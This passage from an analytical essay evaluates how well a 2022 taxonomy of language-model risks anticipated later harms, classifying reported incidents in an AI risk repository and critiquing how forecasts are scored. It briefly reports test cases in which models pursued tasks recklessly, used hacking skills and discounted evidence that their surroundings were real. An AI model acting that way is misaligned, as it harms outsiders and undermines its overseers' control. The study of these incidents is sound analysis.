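The incidents do fit in the Repository of Slattery and colleagues, probably under subdomain 7.1, which covers AI systems that pursue their own goals against human goals or values. Anthropic concluded that in its four cases the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A coder who gave more weight to the mistake about their surroundings might choose subdomain 7.3, on lack of capability or robustness, and one who focused on the models' hacking skills might choose 7.2, on dangerous capabilities.

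The Repository's classification of causes is harder to apply. The models took the actions, but in Anthropic's four cases people had also set up the tests incorrectly. The Repository's team counts a system as deployed once end users are using it, so a test of an unreleased model would come before deployment, even though it can harm outsiders. The 2021 report and the 2022 paper could have covered these incidents, since a test is a form of operation, but they left such behaviour to the literature on AI safety.

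### How good was the foresight?

People have used language models for fraud, cyberattacks and surveillance. The paper was right to class these three risks as likely enough to deserve attention before there were good examples. There is also at least some evidence for most of the other anticipated risks.

The form of the harm was harder to predict. Scam conversations and self-changing malware closely match the 2022 paper's descriptions, but the programmer in Mali, the gap between younger and older workers, and the Kenyan entrepreneurs do not. One reason is that the paper mostly describes models that produce text for a person to use. By 2026, models could also build software and carry out long tasks, so people could misuse them in ways that had little to do with the text they produced.

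It is much less clear whether the categories helped anyone prepare. Four of the seven areas that Anthropic investigates (cyberattacks, influence operations, fraud and surveillance) correspond to the four malicious uses in the 2022 paper. The paper also recommended controlling access to models and monitoring their use, which is how Anthropic found these cases. But any company with a popular chatbot would probably have discovered fraud without the taxonomy. To show that the taxonomy helped, one would need records showing that it led to a decision, such as a laboratory's decision to set up a monitoring team.

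The dating apps show that having a category for fraud is not enough to detect it. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. Weidinger and colleagues had anticipated this difficulty when discussing disinformation, writing that recognising harmful use might require knowing the user's intentions, and that finding these out might be impractical or invade people's privacy. That warning was probably more useful to someone designing a monitoring system than the heading "fraud".

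Judging only the ten listed risks also makes the forecast look better than it was. There are two different measures of success:

- share of predictions that came true = listed risks that occurred / all listed risks
- share of harms foreseen = listed risks that occurred / all risks that occurred

The table gives a rough answer to the first question but none to the second, which requires a list of harms compiled without DeepMind's categories. A paper could do well on the first question and still miss most of what went wrong. About a quarter of the labelled cases in the AI Incident Database are system failures, which the 2022 paper's risk areas did not cover, so the paper would fall well short of a perfect score on the second question.

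Even the first measure favors the paper. The paper gave no dates or probabilities, so a risk that had not yet appeared could not count as a failed prediction. Some headings were so broad that examples were almost certain to appear. Criminals, for instance, use nearly every new means of communication for fraud. Companies also look hardest for the kinds of misuse they already have names for, so their reports are less likely to include harms that nobody listed.
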